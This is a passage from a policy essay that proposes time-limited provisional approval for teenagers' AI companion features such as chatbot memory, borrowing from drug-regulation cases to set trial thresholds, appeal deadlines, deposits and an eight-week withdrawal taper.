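Ending Translarna's authorisation, which nominally lasts one year, took 18 months from the first negative opinion. That was faster than the withdrawal of Makena but slower than those of Avastin and Pepaxto. Translarna stayed on sale throughout, as did a German migraine app whose maker used a court order to keep it listed.

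Japan sets a longer term and requires the maker to apply again when it ends. HeartSheet, a patch of the patient's own muscle cells for severe heart failure, received a five-year approval in 2015 on data from seven patients. Too few patients enrolled in the follow-up study, and the health ministry extended the term. In 2024 its experts concluded that the evidence did not show a benefit, and the product left the market almost nine years after approval. Collategene, a gene therapy for leg ulcers caused by blocked arteries, received a five-year approval in 2019. Its maker, AnGes, applied for full approval in 2023 but withdrew the application in June 2024 when follow-up data did not match the earlier trial's results, and the approval lapsed.

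Neither Japanese product needed a withdrawal hearing like Makena's. The makers had to show that their products worked, and when they could not, the ministry had no approval to revoke. Expiry therefore seems to matter most when a maker has weak results or none and would otherwise stay quiet. When a determined maker has patients' support, as with Translarna, the dispute moves to the renewal and lasts about as long as a withdrawal dispute would.

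Some of the people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed opposed automatic expiry because the FDA could no longer choose to keep a useful drug approved when its trial was late for good reasons. Others worried about the staff time that regular reviews take, at an agency that has recently lost staff. These objections are serious for a drug that keeps people alive, but they weigh less for a chatbot's memory feature, because a teenager who wrongly loses it for six months can get it back.

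The more important choice is whether the feature stays available during a dispute. Makena, Translarna and the migraine app all earned money while they were disputed, so their makers gained from delay. If a companion feature were switched off on the expiry date even with an appeal pending, the company would have a reason to resolve the dispute quickly. The regulator would have to hold its hearing before that date, and a court that treated the scheme as a licence to speak might still require the government to prove its case before the feature was switched off.

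### Switching off a companion

Companies have already removed companion features at short notice. In October 2025 Character.AI announced it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it first limited them to two hours a day, then lowered the limit in steps. In January 2026 Meta said it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had built a new version, while leaving its general assistant available. Both companies acted without a regulator's order, though under pressure from lawsuits and politicians.

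Technically, withdrawing a companion feature takes weeks at most. A gene therapy such as Elevidys is at the other extreme, because doctors cannot remove it from a boy who has received it.

The effects on users are much less clear. Character.AI changed the rules for all its under-18 users at about the same time, which left no similar group on the app for comparison, and no controlled study of the effects seems to have been published. Some users presumably moved to other chatbots, gave a false age or spent more time with friends, but nobody outside the company can tell in what proportions.

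Replika provides further evidence, though about adults. In February 2023, soon after Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, the app stopped engaging in erotic role play. Many users complained that their companion had become cold or turned into someone else. Within weeks the company restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied the episode and found that users who felt their companion had lost its identity were more likely to mourn it and to value the new version less. Their work relied on online posts and surveys of users who felt strongly enough to take part, so it shows that such grief occurs but not how common it is. Bernstein's evidence of users' distress is weaker still, since it consists of a link to a Replika forum.

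Replika's reversal is the clearest sign that users can force a company to back down. Replika had changed the feature abruptly, without explaining it in advance, and much of the anger was about that. Character.AI gave a month's notice and still received complaints, but it kept to its decision.

### What counts as success or failure

The rule below is a proposal with illustrative numbers. It continues the chatbot memory example and assumes a three-year provisional release and the follow-up trial described earlier.

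| Result | Evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The trial rules out a harm of 0.1 standard deviations on loneliness, depression, sleep and time with peers, and shows the benefit the company named | Full approval; incident reports continue |
| Failure through harm | Users do measurably worse on any of the four, or investigators trace serious injuries to the feature | Withdrawal |
| Failure through lack of benefit | The trial rules out harm but shows no benefit | Withdrawal; the company may apply again with a new claim and a new study |
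| Ambiguous | The trial shows a benefit but neither shows nor rules out harm | One extension, closed to new users |
| No result | The company has not delivered the study | The approval expires |

The third row is the most debatable. By the deadline the trial would have ruled out a modest average harm from memory within a year, and a legislator who thinks of chatbots as entertainment might therefore let the feature stay. But rare injuries would still be possible, with no benefit to weigh against them. Witten reasoned the same way about Makena's known side effects.

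The ambiguous row could become a loophole, because a company might prefer an unclear answer to a bad one. The size of the trial largely determines how often that happens. If *n* teenagers in each group finish the study, the margin of error on a difference between the groups is

1.96 × √(2/*n*)

in standard deviations. The feature passes if the measured harm plus this margin stays below 0.1. The trial demonstrates harm if the measured harm is larger than the margin. Anything in between is ambiguous.

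| Finishing in each group | Passes if measured harm is below | Harm demonstrated if above | Chance that a harmless feature passes one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,600 | 0.046 | 0.054 | 95% |
| 1,500 | 0.028 | 0.072 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.088 | 61% |
| 500 | Only if users do better by 0.024 | 0.124 | 35% |

A study that enrolls its full number of participants leaves almost no room for an unclear result. A company that recruits only 1,000 teenagers per group makes an unclear result much more likely, and it should not be rewarded with extra time. The regulator should offer the extension only if the company enrolled the full number on schedule, or if something outside its control, such as a school closure, prevented this.

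One 18-month extension would be enough to enrol more teenagers in three months, follow them for 12 and analyse the results in three. A second extension would repeat the pattern of American paediatric studies, where the FDA's extensions averaged almost three years. The extension would have to include a stricter statistical test, agreed before the trial began, because a second attempt at the same threshold could raise the chance of passing from 2.5% to nearly 5% for a feature whose true harm equals the margin.

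### Who has to prove what

At the deadline, the company should bear the burden of proof. It chose which benefit to claim, received early access by promising follow-up studies, and has had three years to complete them. The regulator would have to prove its case only if it wanted to remove the feature before the deadline, while the company still had time to finish the studies.

Companies most often get around such a rule by reanalysing a failed trial until some group looks better, as happened with Makena and Pepaxto. If a company checks 20 subgroups of users for a benefit that does not exist, and the checks are independent, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one false success at the usual 5% threshold. A benefit found in a subgroup that the protocol did not name could justify a new application and a new trial, but it should not keep the feature on in the meantime.

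A regulator would be right to act on a warning sign even if the study was not designed to look for it. For example, if the loneliest fifth of users did much worse with memory on, the regulator could close the feature to similarly lonely teenagers and order a further study. Mistakenly pausing the feature would leave them without a chatbot's memory for some months, which is much less serious than a child being injured because the regulator mistakenly let it continue.

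The regulator should also have to meet deadlines. In the Pepaxto case the two sides met the deciding official 87 days after the proposal, and the decision took another 144. A companion scheme could finish before the expiry date with this calendar:

| Before expiry | Step |
|---|---|
| Six months | The independent research team gives the results to the regulator, the company and the public on the same day |
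| Five months | The regulator proposes a decision; if it proposes withdrawal, sign-ups stop |
| Four months | The company files any appeal |
| Three months | Public hearing, with teenagers and parents, before an official who took no part in the proposal |
| Two months | Final decision; after a withdrawal, the feature is phased out |
| Expiry | The feature is off for everyone under 18 |

If the regulator missed its own deadline, existing users could keep the feature for up to 60 more days. A longer allowance would let an understaffed agency renew approvals by failing to act.

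The regulator should publish its reasons whatever it decides. Kaltenboeck and colleagues recommend public "After Action Reports" when a surrogate measure fails to predict a benefit, but the FDA must keep confidential much of what companies submit. A statute for companion features could avoid that restriction. If loneliness scores improved in a pilot but the year-long trial found no benefit, the next company should know before it relies on the same scores.

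### Money held back

American insurers have tried paying for drugs with uncertain benefits according to results. Kaltenboeck and colleagues describe one offer to sell a gene therapy for a blood disorder for $2.1 million, paid in five annual instalments. Their institute calculated that the therapy would be worth the price if the maker repaid 80% whenever it failed. But refunds are hard to collect from a bankrupt company, as German insurers also discovered. Insurers would rather withhold part of the payment until the results are in, but small companies resist this because they need the income to pay for their trials.

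A companion company has no insurer to withhold payment, so it would have to put up the money itself. It could make two deposits before release. The first would cover the whole cost of the trial, so that the research team could finish even if the company collapsed. The second would be a guarantee, refunded once the company had supplied the product, data and participants on time, regardless of the results. If the refund depended on a favourable result, the company would have another reason to interfere with the study.

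Each month of delay must reduce the deposit guaranteeing the study by more than the company earns from the delay. At the price of Utah's acne service, 20,000 subscribers would bring in about $100,000 a month, so the company might lose $200,000 of its deposit for each month the study was late. That loss would matter to a small company but hardly to one the size of Meta, which would mostly gain young users' attachment and data from delay, and these are difficult to value in dollars. For large companies, the approval's expiry date is the stronger sanction, together with a rule that a company with an overdue study cannot apply to release any other feature to minors.

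Keeping a feature on after its approval ended would need to carry a much heavier penalty. If a statute copied New York's maximum of $25,000 per violation and counted each teenager's account as a violation, a company with 20,000 such accounts could face up to $500 million in penalties.

Users could also move to an app that ignored the law. Bernstein suggests requiring Apple and Google to remove such apps from their American stores, and notes that the United States has fought online gambling by putting pressure on payment processors. Neither measure would reach a free chatbot on a foreign website, but most teenagers would probably not look for one.

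### A taper for existing users

Eight weeks would give teenagers time to adjust, twice what Character.AI allowed. A possible schedule for memory is:

- In the first week, the company tells the teenager and a parent what will change, when and why, in plain language and not in the companion's voice.
- For the next two weeks, users can download their conversations, and the chatbot stops storing new personal details.
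- From the fourth week, it no longer raises past troubles unprompted, but it can answer if the user mentions them.
- In the last week, it reminds the user of the date and suggests people to talk to, and then the company switches memory off and deletes the stored details that investigators do not need.

Withdrawing a feature gradually softens the loss for users but prolongs the harm, so the length of the taper should depend on how harmful the feature is. Among 20,000 users, a feature that causes one extra serious event per 10,000 users a year would cause about 0.3 extra events during an eight-week taper. A feature that doubles a background rate of 0.5% a year would cause about 15. In the second case, the company should switch the feature off the same day, offer every user a crisis contact, and have staff ready to call users whose recent conversations mention self-harm.

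Nobody knows whether an eight-week taper is better or worse than a two-week one. Sadness at parting grew in Kirk and colleagues' trial, which might be a reason to keep the taper short. When the regulator ends a feature for lack of benefit, a few more weeks of use would carry little risk, so it could randomly assign users to the two lengths. If 5,000 users in each group answered a questionnaire three months later, the regulator could detect a difference in loneliness of about 0.06 standard deviations and use the better schedule for the next withdrawal.
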